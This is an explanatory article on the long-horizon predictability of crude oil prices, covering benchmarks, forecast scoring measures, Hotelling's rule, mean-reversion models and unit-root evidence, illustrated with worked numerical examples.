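# Are crude oil prices predictable over long horizons?

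## Oil prices, forecast horizons and how forecasts are scored

Crude oil price forecasts estimate what a barrel of unrefined petroleum will cost weeks, months or years from now. Central banks use them in their economic projections, airlines use them to set fares, and utilities use them to decide whether to build new plants, according to *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (2011), a survey of the field by Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson. Much of the research tests whether a forecasting method is more accurate than simply assuming that the price will stay where it is today.

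A forecast of "no change" can fail badly. Futures on Brent, the North Sea benchmark, settled at $58.92 a barrel on 16 December 2025 and at $118.35 on 31 March 2026, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026). Between those dates, war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Whether forecasters can do better than "no change" over long horizons depends partly on which oil price they forecast, how far ahead they look, and how their errors are measured.

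### Which price

Crude oils differ in density and sulphur content, and traders price most of them at an agreed premium or discount to a few benchmark grades. The US Energy Information Administration's *Benchmarks play an important role in pricing crude oil* (2014) describes the two that matter most here. West Texas Intermediate (WTI) is a light, low-sulphur American crude traded at Cushing, Oklahoma. Brent is a blend of North Sea crudes, and sellers in Europe, Africa, Australia and parts of Asia price their oil against it. The two prices usually move together but are not equal. On 4 December 2026, Brent futures settled at $91.63 and WTI futures at $83.15, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026).

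Economists often prefer a third series, the US refiners' acquisition cost, which is what refiners pay for crude, including transport and fees. It has domestic, imported and composite versions, all starting in 1974. Alquist and colleagues regard the imported version as a good proxy for the world market.

A spot price is the price of a single cargo for immediate or near-immediate delivery. A futures price is one that buyer and seller agree today for delivery in a stated later month, and the "front-month" contract is the one with the earliest delivery month still trading. The gap between spot and front-month prices is normally narrow. In early April 2026, however, spot Brent stood more than $25 above the front-month future, according to EIA's *Brent crude oil spot prices surge past futures price in April* (2026), because buyers were scrambling for oil they could have at once. It happened again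 in the autumn. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the average Brent spot price for October at $124, which is higher than any front-month settlement of the year up to late November. A forecast of $124 for October would have been exactly right for the spot price and too high for the future on every day of the month. (How well futures prices forecast later spot prices is a separate matter.)

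All these are nominal prices, in the dollars of the day. A real price takes out general inflation. The formula in EIA's *Real Prices Viewer* (2026) is

real price in month A = nominal price in month A × (consumer price index in the base month ÷ consumer price index in month A).

If oil cost $60 when the price index stood at 200, and the index now stands at 300, the old price is $90 in today's money. Changing the base month rescales the whole series of real prices but doesn't affect its percentage changes. The difference between real and nominal prices hardly matters over a few weeks, but it does over ten years. With inflation at 2.5% a year, a barrel whose real price stays constant costs 28% more in nominal dollars after ten years. A forecaster who predicts no change in the nominal price over that period is therefore predicting a substantial fall in the real price.

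The EIA computes monthly oil prices as simple averages of daily closing prices, according to its *Definitions, Sources and Explanatory Notes*. A monthly average is therefore a less up-to-date starting point for a forecast than the last price of the month.

Most studies also leave out, or treat separately, everything before 1973. Until then, the WTI price stayed fixed for long stretches between jumps. Each month the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil production in the state, and similar bodies elsewhere in the United States forecast the next month's demand and set the permitted output to match, so swings in demand mostly changed the quantity of oil rather than its price. A no-change forecast would have been exactly right in most of those months, but that is little evidence of how it would do in a market where the price moves every day. Ordinary time-series models also cannot generate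 a price that behaves this way. Alquist and colleagues cite a test that rejects, with a p-value of 0.001, the hypothesis that the relation between the real oil price and later US economic growth was the same before and after the end of 1973. They advise against combining data from the two periods, even when prices are adjusted for inflation.

Price data for the years just after 1973 are also problematic, because US regulation of domestic prices continued until the mid-1980s. Between 1974 and 1976, the real cost of imported crude to refiners fell while the real WTI price rose. The choice of price series matters much less from 1986 onwards.

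### How far ahead is "long"

Researchers define "long-term" differently. In *Beyond One-Step-Ahead Forecasting*, Xiong, Bao and Hu (2013) test neural networks on weekly WTI prices, forecasting 4 to 24 weeks ahead, and call 20 and 24 weeks long-term. Alquist and colleagues call everything up to a year "short-horizon". A result at 24 weeks can therefore count as long-run evidence in one literature and short-run evidence in another. Backtests of economic models often stop at 12 or 24 months, studies of futures prices reach five to seven years, and a few exercises extend to 15 years.

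Different users need forecasts over different horizons. A refiner plans crude purchases and storage over weeks and months, while a central bank needs oil price forecasts for the two years or so that its inflation forecast covers. An investor in a new oil field may wait five years or more for the first barrel and then depend on the price for another decade, so accuracy at 24 weeks is of little use.

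### The no-change forecast

Write S(t) for the price now and S(t+h) for the price h periods later. In a random walk, each new price is the old one plus a shock that nobody can predict from past prices:

S(t+1) = S(t) + e(t+1), where the expected value of e(t+1) is zero.

Future shocks average out to nothing in expectation, so the best forecast at every horizon is the current price:

forecast of S(t+h), made at time t = S(t).

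The no-change forecast is that the future oil price will equal today's price. It requires no other data and no estimation, which is a large part of why it is hard to beat.

The no-change forecast can be the best one available and still have large errors. If monthly price shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of about $5, its typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, to about $17 after 12 months and $39 after 60. Errors that large could make a five-year forecast nearly useless for deciding whether to drill. If no model beats the no-change forecast in a particular test, the price may still not be a random walk, because the models may be poor or the sample too short to reveal a weak pattern.

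### Fitting the past and forecasting it

One way to look for predictability is to fit a model to the whole sample and test whether some variable, such as world industrial production, helps explain later oil prices when the model also includes past oil prices. Economists call this a test of Granger causality. Alquist and colleagues find a good deal of such predictability after 1973, most clearly from a measure of global economic activity that one of them, Lutz Kilian, built from shipping rates.

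The other way is a backtest. The researcher picks a past date, estimates the model on data up to that date only, forecasts h periods ahead, moves the date forward and repeats, then compares the forecasts with what happened. Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026) do this in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, using data on refiners' real costs from January 1975 to February 2025. They re-estimate their models every month on a growing sample and score forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead from 2008 onwards, then again from 2013 onwards to see whether the choice of period matters. Xiong and colleagues used a simpler design with a single split. They fitted their models to 418 weeks of data up to January 2008 and tested them on the next 208 weeks. That test period includes the fall in price from $145 in July 2008 to $30 in December, so this one episode can strongly affect the scores.

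Predictability in the whole sample is necessary for success in a backtest but does not guarantee it. The main reason is estimation error. Estimating k coefficients from n observations raises the variance of a regression's forecast errors by a fraction of roughly k/n. For example, a model with 12 monthly lags of the oil price, 12 lags of another variable and a constant has 25 coefficients. With 20 years of monthly data, or 240 observations, estimating them adds about 10% to the variance. If the lags truly account for 5% of the variance of monthly price changes, the model's squared errors would be 0.95 times those of the no-change forecast if the coefficients were known perfectly. With estimated coefficients they are about 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.05 times, so the model forecasts worse than no-change even though the relationship is real. Relationships also shift, as in 1973, and a whole-sample fit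 may rely on revised statistics that nobody had at the time.

### Scoring the errors

Four invented forecasts, each made 12 months ahead, show how the usual measures work. All figures are in dollars, and an error is the outcome minus the forecast.

| Forecast | Price at the start (also the no-change forecast) | Model's forecast | Price 12 months later | Model's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
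| A | 60 | 66 | 70 | +4 | +10 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 84 | +8 | +4 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 70 | −20 | −30 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 68 | −7 | −2 |

**MSPE ratio.** The mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is the average of the squared errors. It is (16 + 64 + 400 + 49) ÷ 4 = 132.25 for the model and (100 + 16 + 900 + 4) ÷ 4 = 255 for the no-change forecast. The ratio is 0.52, and a ratio below 1 favours the model. Squaring the errors overstates the improvement in dollars. The square root of 0.52 is 0.72, so the typical error falls by 28%, not 48%. Squaring also gives large errors most of the weight. Without forecast C, the price collapse, the ratio is 1.08, which favours the no-change forecast.

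The **symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE)** divides each absolute error by the sum of forecast and outcome, then averages the results and multiplies by 100. For forecast A, this is 4 ÷ (70 + 66), or 2.9%. The average is 6.3 for the model and 7.3 for no change. Xiong and colleagues use this version. Other researchers divide by the average of forecast and outcome, which doubles every score, so SMAPEs from different papers may not be comparable. Despite its name, the measure gives a worse score to a forecast that is too low than to one that is too high by the same amount. When the outcome is 70, a forecast of 90 scores 12.5 and a forecast of 50 scores 16.7.

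The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average size of the one-step price changes in the data used to fit the model. If those earlier prices were 58, 61, 56 and 60, the changes were 3, 5 and 4, which average 4. The model's average absolute error is 9.75, so its MASE is 9.75 ÷ 4, or 2.44. The no-change forecast's MASE is 11.5 ÷ 4, or 2.88. Because MASE divides long-horizon errors by one-step changes, a value above 1 doesn't show that a model was less accurate than the no-change forecast over the same horizon.

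**Share of correct directions.** The model predicted the direction correctly for A and C and wrongly for B and D. Its share is therefore 50%, no better than tossing a coin, even though the same forecasts nearly halved the MSPE. The no-change forecast predicts no direction, and studies differ in how they treat it. The formula in Xiong and colleagues counts a predicted change of zero as correct, so a one-step no-change forecast would score 100%. As printed, the formula also measures direction from the price one week before the target date, whatever the horizon. Someone forecasting 24 weeks ahead could not have known that price.

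Some recent studies forecast a range of outcomes rather than a single price. They use a quantile score, which weights errors differently depending on whether the forecast is too high or too low. For the 10% quantile, the level that the price should fall below one time in ten, the score penalizes a forecast above the actual price nine times as heavily as one below it by the same amount.

Unlike these measures, the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, assesses whether a model's lead could be luck. For each date, it takes the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss (squared errors, say), then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would readily produce. In the invented example, the four differences are 84, −48, 500 and −45. Their average is 123, but they vary so much that it is only about one standard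 error from zero, and researchers usually want about two. In *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026), a backtest of real Brent prices from January 2020 to February 2026, one model's score for the 5% quantile was about 20% better than the no-change benchmark's at one month ahead, but the test still could not rule out equal accuracy.

Forecasts are harder to test over long horizons because they overlap. Five-year forecasts made in January and February share 59 of their 60 months, so their errors are nearly the same. Adjusting the standard error can account for the overlap, but it adds no information. Alquist and colleagues scored their short-horizon forecasts over the 19 years from 1991 to 2009, which would fit only three non-overlapping five-year spans, or one 15-year span. They also warn that when a model includes the no-change forecast as a special case, the commonly used tests actually check for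 predictability in the underlying process. Researchers who use those tests will conclude too often that the model forecasts better, so results that are only just significant deserve some suspicion.

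## What economic theory and the long price record suggest

A forecasting model can do well in a backtest by luck, so it matters whether economics gives any reason to expect oil prices to be predictable years ahead. Economic theory offers several such reasons, but they conflict with one another.

### Hotelling's rule

The oldest comes from Harold Hotelling, an American economist who published a theory of exhaustible resources in 1931. The owner of an oil reservoir can pump a barrel today and earn interest on the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If owners expect the profit on a barrel to grow more slowly than the interest rate, they pump now, which lowers today's price and leaves less oil for the future. If they expect it to grow faster, they wait. They are indifferent only when the profit, meaning the price P minus the cost M of extracting one more barrel, rises at the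 interest rate r:

P(t) − M(t) = (P(0) − M(0)) × (1 + r)^t

Economists call this profit the scarcity rent. If extraction cost nothing, oil at $70 with an interest rate of 4% a year would reach about $104 after ten years. (These are real prices if the interest rate is real.) If extraction costs a constant $40, the rent starts at $30 and grows to $44, so the price reaches $84. If better technology instead cuts the extraction cost by 4% a year, the price after ten years is $71. A no-change forecast would then be only $1 too low, even though the rent had followed Hotelling's rule.

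The rule gives the slope of the price path. The starting point depends on how much oil there is, because output over all future years has to add up to the recoverable stock. Bernard, Khalaf and Kichian (2004), in *Structural Change and Forecasting Long-Run Energy Prices*, give a version in which extraction costs a constant c per barrel and buyers spend a fixed amount A on oil each year, whatever its price. With reserves of R barrels, the price is

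P(t) = c + c × e^(rt) ÷ (e^(rcR/A) − 1).

In the example above, with a cost of $40 and a rent of $30, doubling the reserves cuts the rent to $9 and today's price from $70 to $49. One piece of news about reserves can therefore move the price more in a day than the rule moves it in ten years.

Hotelling assumed that owners compete and know the size of the stock, future demand and future costs. In practice, governments control most of the remaining oil, and nobody knows the other three things. *Understanding Crude Oil Prices* (Hamilton, 2009) shows that the real price fell steadily between 1957 and 1967 and steeply between 1982 and 1986. Economists have adapted the theory so that technical progress, unexpected discoveries or a new substitute can each produce a falling price. *Non-renewable Resource Prices* (Lee, List and Strazicich, 2006) lists variants that allow falling, flat or U-shaped paths.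 A theory that can fit all of those after the event is of little use for forecasting. According to Hamilton, many economists think exhaustibility has had little or no influence on past oil prices.

He did suggest that this might be changing. In April 2008 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he had ordered some new discoveries left untapped for future generations, which is close to what Hotelling's reservoir owner would do. But the price collapse later that year is hard to explain as a change in long-run scarcity. For the period after 1973, Alquist and colleagues find that the oil price did not grow at the interest rate "even approximately", and that short-term interest rates do not help to predict it. (Backtests of the rule as a forecasting formula are a separate matter.)

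### Storage and expected price changes

Storage limits how fast traders can expect the price to rise. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel, storing a barrel for a year costs $5 and the interest rate is 4%. A trader who borrows the money to buy and store a barrel will owe (70 + 5) × 1.04 = $78 at the end of the year. If traders expected a price above $78, they would buy oil now and store it. That would raise today's price and add to next year's supply until the expected profit disappeared. The limit is higher when tanks are nearly full and storage is expensive.

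An expected fall has no comparable limit. Traders who expect oil to drop from $100 to $80 next year can sell what they have in storage, but they cannot bring next year's oil to market now. Refineries and pipelines also need some oil on hand to keep running. Once stocks fall to that minimum, the spot price can stay far above the price everyone expects later. Companies holding the remaining oil accept the expected loss because running out would cost them more. Economists call this benefit of having oil on hand the convenience yield. A forecaster therefore has the best reason to predict a fall, rather than no change, during a shortage.

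Hamilton draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. Between 1970 and early 2008, quarterly changes in the real oil price had a standard deviation of about 15%. He finds it inconceivable that convenience yields or attitudes to risk could vary by nearly that much from quarter to quarter, so most large price changes must be surprises. This seems right for ordinary quarters but too strong for severe shortages. In early April 2026, spot Brent cost over $25 more than front-month futures, and traders were evidently paying that premium, more than a fifth of the futures price, to have oil at once.

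A predictable fall in the spot price is also compatible with an efficient market, in which nobody can expect to earn easy profits from public information. If spot oil costs $100 and everyone expects $80 in a year, the one-year futures price will be about $80, plus or minus a risk premium. Someone who sells the future at $80 and later buys oil at $80 to deliver makes nothing. Schwartz and Smith (2000), in *Short-Term Variations and Long-Term Dynamics in Commodity Prices*, compare the convenience yield to the dividend on a share. Investors know that a share price tends to drop when the company pays its dividend, but they can't profit from knowing it.

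In equilibrium, the expected change in the spot price equals interest plus storage costs, minus the convenience yield, with an adjustment for risk. It is zero only when these terms cancel out. Wu and McCallum (2005), in *Do Oil Futures Prices Help Predict Future Oil Prices?*, use this relationship to explain why the oil price need not rise at the interest rate, as it would in Hotelling's simplest case. Work by Lutz Kilian and Clara Vega, which Alquist and colleagues describe, also suggests that oil is more than a financial asset. It found no systematic response of the oil price to news about the US economy within a month, although share and bond prices respond quickly. Old economic data could therefore still help to predict oil prices, even when share prices already reflect it.

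### Production cost as an anchor

If the price stays well above what new oil costs to produce, companies drill more and keep running old wells they had planned to shut. If it stays well below, the producers with the highest costs leave. Schwartz and Smith use this entry and exit to explain why commodity prices return towards a long-run level. Buyers reinforce this tendency by using less oil when it is expensive.

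Consumers and producers both respond slowly to price changes. Hamilton illustrates the short run with a price elasticity of demand of −0.10, so a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 1%. At that elasticity, the price would have to double if world output had to fall by 10% in a year. Over several years, drivers can replace their cars and companies can open new fields, but shortages can still limit new supply. Canada's oil sands produced 1.3 million barrels a day in 2008 and were very profitable, as oil prices went above $140 a barrel. Yet the industry expected to produce only 4 million barrels a day by 2020 because water, natural gas, pipelines and labour were in short supply.

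The long-run level can also move. New technology, depletion, inflation and politics all change what the next barrel costs to produce. Once companies learned to extract oil from American shale cheaply and on a large scale, for example, a price that had seemed low enough to drive producers out could instead attract new ones. A forecaster who expects the price to return to its average over the past ten or twenty years assumes that no such change has happened.

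The anchor also depends on whether anyone can bring new oil to market. In *Three Epochs of Oil* (2009), Dvir and Rogoff argue that this explains why price shocks have lasted much longer in some periods than in others. American railroads controlled the transport of oil in the 1860s and 1870s, and the exporters' cartel OPEC controlled most of the easily exploited reserves from the early 1970s. In both periods a fast-growing economy raised demand while a few players could restrict supply, and high prices persisted. In between, supply responded quickly enough that even the two world wars had little effect on the price.

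When traders think a shortage is temporary, they sell stored oil, which dampens the price rise. When they think demand will keep growing, they buy oil and store it, which raises today's price further. A jump in price may therefore be a reason to expect a fall or the start of a lasting change, and forecasters have to decide which.

### The Schwartz-Smith model

Schwartz and Smith built this uncertainty into a model that splits the logarithm of the spot price into two parts, a temporary deviation D and a long-run level L:

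ln S(t) = D(t) + L(t)

expected D(t+h) = D(t) × e^(−κh)

L(t+h) = L(t) + μh + accumulated random shocks

The deviation shrinks towards zero at a rate κ, so its half-life is ln 2 ÷ κ, but new shocks keep creating deviations. The level is a random walk with an average drift of μ a year. The price is a random walk with drift if only the level varies, and it always returns to a known path if only the deviation varies.

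Neither part can be observed directly, so Schwartz and Smith inferred both from futures prices. Distant contracts mainly reflect the level, and the difference between near and distant contracts reflects the deviation. They used weekly futures prices from January 1990 to February 1995 and a second set from the energy company Enron, which covered January 1993 to May 1996 and included contracts up to nine years ahead. The estimated half-life of the deviation was about six months in the first set and seven in the second. In the second half of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the spot price went above $40 while the estimated long-run level reached only $25. The model therefore implied that the spot price would fall by more than a third.

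A price can be predictable in this way and still wander without limit. In the first set of estimates, temporary deviations add at most about 17% to the standard deviation of the forecast error at any horizon. Shocks to the level add 14.5% after one year and 46% after ten, and their contribution keeps growing. On 16 May 1996, the spot price was $19.61 and the estimated level was $17.41. The model could predict that most of the $2.20 gap would close within two years, but it provided almost no information about where the level would be in 2006.

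The short half-lives are limited evidence that spot prices are predictable, because they measure how quickly futures prices implied that deviations would fade, which may differ from how quickly they actually faded. When Schwartz and Smith let the two speeds differ, they estimated the actual rate at 1.79 a year, with a standard error of 0.87. Two standard errors either side gives half-lives from about two months to 14 years. Their estimates of the level's drift were also imprecise, at −1.25% a year in one data set and −3.86% in the other, each with a standard error of more than 7 percentage points. They used an assumed drift of 3% instead when they drew their forecasts.

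Later events suggest that the model also understated how far the level could move. Its 1996 forecast implies a median price of about $27 for 2011. *The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation* (Knittel and Pindyck, 2013) reports that US crude climbed back to $110 in 2011, after the spike and collapse of 2008. That price is about three standard deviations above the median, and under the model the chance of a price that high was roughly one in a thousand. The model was based on three years of fairly quiet data, which were not enough to show how large the permanent shocks could be.

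### A century and a half of prices

Longer records should help show whether oil prices are predictable. Economists usually begin with a unit-root test, which checks whether shocks to a price are permanent, as in a random walk, or fade as the price returns to an average or trend. The standard version, the Dickey-Fuller test, regresses the change in the price on its previous level. The true coefficient is zero for a random walk and negative for a price that reverts, because such a price tends to fall when it is high.

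Slow reversion is very hard to detect this way. If half of any gap closes in five years, the coefficient in annual data is about −0.13. With 50 years of data its standard error is about 0.07, so the typical result is about 1.9 standard errors below zero. Rejecting a random walk requires about 2.9 when the average also has to be estimated. Monthly data don't help, because the coefficient and its standard error shrink together and the ratio stays at 1.9. It would take about 120 years of data for a typical result to reach the cut-off. A test on 50 years of prices will therefore probably fail to reject a random walk, even if oil prices do revert slowly.

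Pindyck (1999), in *The Long-Run Evolution of Energy Prices*, examined whether up to 127 years of oil, coal and natural gas prices could help forecast prices 20 years or more ahead. He reasoned that the oil price should return to long-run marginal cost, and that this cost should follow a trend whose level and slope change with demand, reserves and extraction costs. The real oil price appeared to revert to a U-shaped trend. However, according to the summary in *Small Trends and Big Cycles in Crude Oil Prices* (Mu and Ye, 2015), it reverted so slowly that a random walk was not a bad assumption for practical purposes.

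Bernard and colleagues tested the moving trend on Pindyck's own data. They generated artificial price histories from a model with a fixed trend and checked how often a moving trend would improve the fit by as much as it did in the real data. This happened about 1% of the time for natural gas. For oil, it happened 57% of the time with the general model and 43% with the version Pindyck had chosen, so the oil data did not support a moving trend. The tests assumed that prices revert to something, so they cannot show whether prices revert at all. *An Identification-Robust Test for Time-Varying Parameters in the Dynamics of Energy Prices*, a later paper on the same class of models, also found no support for moving trends in oil prices and favoured a random walk for forecasting them.

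Other economists disagreed about whether prices revert at all. Mu and Ye describe three teams who studied resource prices up to 1990. Peter Berck and Michael Roberts concluded that oil shocks were permanent, while Ashley Ahrens and Vijaya Sharma concluded that the oil price reverts to a fixed trend. Lee and colleagues showed that the result depends heavily on the sample period and on how the test treats sudden shifts in the price level. They could reproduce Berck and Roberts's findings by starting in 1940 instead of 1870. A single lasting shift can also lead a standard test to indicate wrongly that all shocks are permanent. When Lee and colleagues allowed for two such breaks, they rejected a unit root for all 11 fuels and metals they studied, though for three only at the 10% level.

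The important break in oil prices is around 1973. Mu and Ye found a single shift in the level of annual real prices between 1861 and 2010, and dated it to 1973. They rejected a unit root when they allowed for one break. They estimated the half-life of price shocks at 5.2 years, or 2.6 years around a U-shaped trend. However, one of their two unit-root tests placed the break in 1920 and the other in 1974. Lee and colleagues warn that the second type of test can falsely reject a unit root when the series contains a break.

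I find a more basic problem in using such results to forecast.

Breaks in the price level can be identified only afterwards. A forecaster in 1974 who relied on a century of mean reversion would have predicted a return to the old level, which never came. Dvir and Rogoff put the average price at $17 for 1878–1972 and $44 for 1973–2008, both in 2007 dollars.

Their paper also explains why Pindyck and Hamilton reached opposite conclusions. Pindyck treated the whole record as one series, while Hamilton looked only at quarterly real prices from 1970 to early 2008. Hamilton's results were all consistent with a random walk without drift. Past price changes, interest rates and US economic growth did not help predict the next quarter's change. The price had risen more than fivefold, but quarterly changes were so erratic that he could not rule out an average of zero. He considered "no change" a reasonable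 but very uncertain forecast for a quarter, a year or a decade. With oil at $115 in early 2008, his 95% range for the price four years later was $34 to $391.

Dvir and Rogoff tested for changes in how long price shocks last and found that they were highly persistent before about 1877 and after about 1972 but faded much faster in between, though the dates are uncertain by several years. Much of the long record's evidence for reversion therefore comes from a period when supply could expand easily and, for its last few decades, American regulators adjusted output to demand. Joutz and Yucel, in *Revisiting "The Long-Run Evolution of Energy Prices"*, extended Pindyck's data to 2012 and found unit roots in all three energy prices, along with signs that their behaviour had shifted again since 1996. The period since 1973 is the most relevant to a forecaster today, but it is less than half the length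 needed for the test to detect a five-year half-life.

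## Why one-step accuracy says little about the long run: worked calculations

The record since 1973 contains hundreds of one-month outcomes but few long-run ones, so it is easier to compare models on their one-month forecasts. But the model that best forecasts next month may not be the best for later years, and Xiong and colleagues call comparisons of one-step forecasts "of limited use" for this reason. The calculations below show how limited that use is.

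### One model at several horizons

Let x(t) be the logarithm of the real oil price. Suppose the price reverts to a long-run level m that the forecaster knows. Each month a fraction φ of the gap survives, and a shock e with variance σ² arrives:

x(t+1) − m = φ × (x(t) − m) + e(t+1)

The half-life of a gap is ln 0.5 ÷ ln φ months. A half-life of five years, close to the 5.2 years that Mu and Ye estimated for oil, means φ = 0.9885. The best forecast h months ahead shrinks today's gap by φ^h:

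forecast of x(t+h) = m + φ^h × (x(t) − m)

Its errors come only from shocks that arrive after the forecast, so its mean squared prediction error is

MSPE of the correct forecast = (1 − φ^(2h)) × σ² ÷ (1 − φ²).

The no-change forecast suffers the same shocks and also misses the predictable part of the move, which is (1 − φ^h) times the gap. The gap has a variance of σ² ÷ (1 − φ²) and is unrelated to future shocks, so the two squared errors add up:

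MSPE of no change = [(1 − φ^(2h)) + (1 − φ^h)²] × σ² ÷ (1 − φ²) = 2 × (1 − φ^h) × σ² ÷ (1 − φ²).

Since 1 − φ^(2h) equals (1 − φ^h) × (1 + φ^h), dividing the first by the second gives

MSPE ratio = (1 + φ^h) ÷ 2.

With a five-year half-life, the correct forecast lowers the MSPE by 0.6% at one month, 6.5% at one year and 25% at five years. The gain approaches 50% at very long horizons.

A gain of 0.6% is almost impossible to detect. The usual one-month form of the Diebold-Mariano test treats each month's difference in squared errors as independent, and it would take about 230 years of forecasts for a typical result to reach two standard errors. (Averaging daily prices into monthly ones can create a larger one-month gain than this where no real predictability exists.) Someone who compared the model with the no-change forecast on 20 or 30 years of data would probably report that the two were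 equally good, which is nearly true at one month.

### An oil field that breaks even at $85

Suppose oil costs $100 and its long-run level is $60, both in today's money. The no-change forecast is $100 at every horizon. The mean-reverting forecast is $99.4 for next month and $77.5 for five years ahead. The two forecasts differ by 60 cents next month and by $22.5 after five years. If prices are as volatile as Hamilton found, a typical shock next month is almost $9.

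A company is considering an oil field that will start producing in five years and needs $85 a barrel to break even. If the price stays at $100, the field earns $15 a barrel. Under the other forecast, the price falls to $77.50 by then and the field loses $7.50 a barrel. That forecast continues down to $68 after ten years and $64 after fifteen. Whether the company should invest depends on which forecast is right, and next month's price provides almost no evidence about that.

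These are median forecasts, so the price is equally likely to end up above or below them. Since a price can rise by more dollars than it can fall, the average outcome is higher than the median. If monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 8.7%, equivalent to Hamilton's 15% a quarter, the average outcome is about $88 after five years, $80 after ten and $75 after fifteen. A company that cares about average revenue would therefore expect the field to make a little money at first but lose money over ten years of production. The decision stays the same here, but a break-even price of $78 would have reversed it.

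The assumed long-run level of $60 matters more. In Schwartz and Smith's model, this level is uncertain. If it were $80, the median forecast for five years ahead would be $89, above the field's break-even price. The forecast for next month would be $99.7 instead of $99.4, so one more month of data would hardly help to tell the two levels apart.

### Extrapolating growth

A model that is accurate one month ahead can also fail badly over longer horizons. Suppose the price has been rising and a model correctly predicts 2% growth next month, from $100 to $102. Repeating that growth for 60 months multiplies the $100 price by 1.02^60, or about 3.28, which gives a forecast of $328.

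Now suppose the momentum is real but halves every month. The price grows 2% next month, then 1%, then 0.5%, for a total rise of about 4%, so the correct five-year forecast is about $104. This model and simple extrapolation both predict $102 for next month, so they would be equally accurate one month ahead, even though the extrapolated five-year forecast is more than three times as high. The no-change forecast of $100 would be less accurate than both next month but far more accurate than simple extrapolation over five years.

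### Estimating how fast prices revert

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows φ. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it from past prices, and the usual method, least squares, makes prices appear to revert faster than they do. About half of this bias comes from estimating the long-run level from the same sample. A slow-moving price can spend years above or below its true long-run level, but the sample average follows it, so the price seems to stay closer to that level and return to it sooner than it does. The other half would remain even if the forecaster knew the level, because each shock also moves the later prices from which least squares estimates φ.

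The standard approximation for the whole bias is

average estimate of φ − true φ = −(1 + 3φ) ÷ n,

where n is the number of observations. With 240 months and a true φ of 0.9885, the bias is −0.0165, so the average estimate is 0.972. An error of less than two hundredths turns a half-life of five years into one of about two. The same formula makes a pure random walk look as if half of every gap closed in three and a half years. These figures are rough. *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter in Continuous Time* (2009) tested a similar formula, for a series whose long-run level is known, by simulation and found that it works poorly when reversion is slow, which is exactly the case that matters for oil.

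In the example with oil at $100, the biased model forecasts $98.60 for next month, only 80 cents below the correct forecast. Its five-year forecast is $66, more than $11 too low. Even with the correct long-run level, the model is less accurate than a no-change forecast at one month, with an MSPE ratio of 1.006, and it remains less accurate up to a horizon of a little over two years. At five years the ratio is 0.85, so the model is clearly more accurate, and a researcher who rejected it for its one-month record would discard the better five-year forecast.

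*How Persistent Are Shocks to World Commodity Prices?* (Cashin, Liang and McDermott, 2000) corrects for the bias by calculating the median least-squares estimate for each possible true value of φ, then finding the true value whose median matches the estimate from the data. With 60 observations and a model that includes a trend, this method corrects an estimate of 0.85 to 1, which means that shocks never fade. Sixty years of annual prices could therefore appear to have a half-life of about four years even if shocks to them were permanent. Using monthly real prices from 1957 to 1998, the paper found half-lives of more than five years for most individual commodities. The ranges around these estimates were typically wide, so most of the uncertainty remains after the bias is corrected.

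Random estimation error adds to the problem. Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, give an approximation for the MSPE that a forecaster adds by estimating both φ and the long-run level:

added MSPE = (σ² ÷ n) × [h² × φ^(2h−2) + ((1 − φ^h) ÷ (1 − φ))²]

The bracket equals 2 at one month and about 2,800 at five years. With 240 months of data, estimation therefore adds less than 1% to the unavoidable squared error at one month and 36% at five years. The following table gives the MSPE ratios, relative to a no-change forecast, that their formulas imply for oil prices with a true half-life of five years.

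| Horizon | Level and speed known | Speed known, level estimated | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.994 | 0.997 | 1.003 |
| 1 year | 0.935 | 0.966 | 1.023 |
| 5 years | 0.750 | 0.869 | 1.018 |
| 10 years | 0.625 | 0.804 | 0.954 |

In the last column, a forecaster with the right kind of model and 20 years of data still does slightly worse than no change at five years. Judging by the middle column, the forecaster may do better by fixing the half-life at a plausible value and estimating only the level. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues tried this on the real exchange rates of nine currencies. They set the half-life to five years, estimated the level from the previous 15 years of data, and forecast up to five years ahead from 1990 to 2012. On average, the MSPE was 9% lower than that of no change at two years and 23% lower at five. When they also estimated the half-life, the model did considerably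 worse than no change.

In their results, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.04 at one month and 0.53 at five years, so the one-month record was a poor guide to long-run predictability. However, the 22 years of outcomes contain little more than four separate five-year periods, and exchange rates have a more stable anchor than oil, whose long-run price level seems to have shifted around 1973. *Forecasting crude oil prices with DSGE models* (Rubaszek, 2019) nevertheless similarly concludes that oil forecasts should exploit the mean reversion of the real price over long horizons.

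### Iterated, direct and multiple-output forecasts

Forecasters can make a five-year forecast in three ways. In the notation used here, f is a fitted model, d is the number of past prices it uses, and x̂ is a forecast.

The **iterated strategy** fits a model for the next month and feeds its forecasts back in:

x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−d+1))

x̂(t+2) = f(x̂(t+1), x(t), …, x(t−d+2)), and so on.

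Once the horizon exceeds d months, every input to the model is a forecast. Errors in the fitted model accumulate, and if oil prices were chaotic, tiny errors in the starting price would also grow exponentially.

The **direct strategy** fits a separate model for each horizon and uses only observed prices as inputs:

x̂(t+h) = f_h(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−d+1)).

The **multiple-output strategy** fits one model that predicts the whole path up to the longest horizon, H, at once:

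(x̂(t+1), …, x̂(t+H)) = F(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−d+1)).

Unlike separate direct models, it can use the fact that prices in neighbouring months tend to move together. It should do well when the same features of past prices are useful at many horizons, and badly when forecasts one month ahead and five years ahead need different models.

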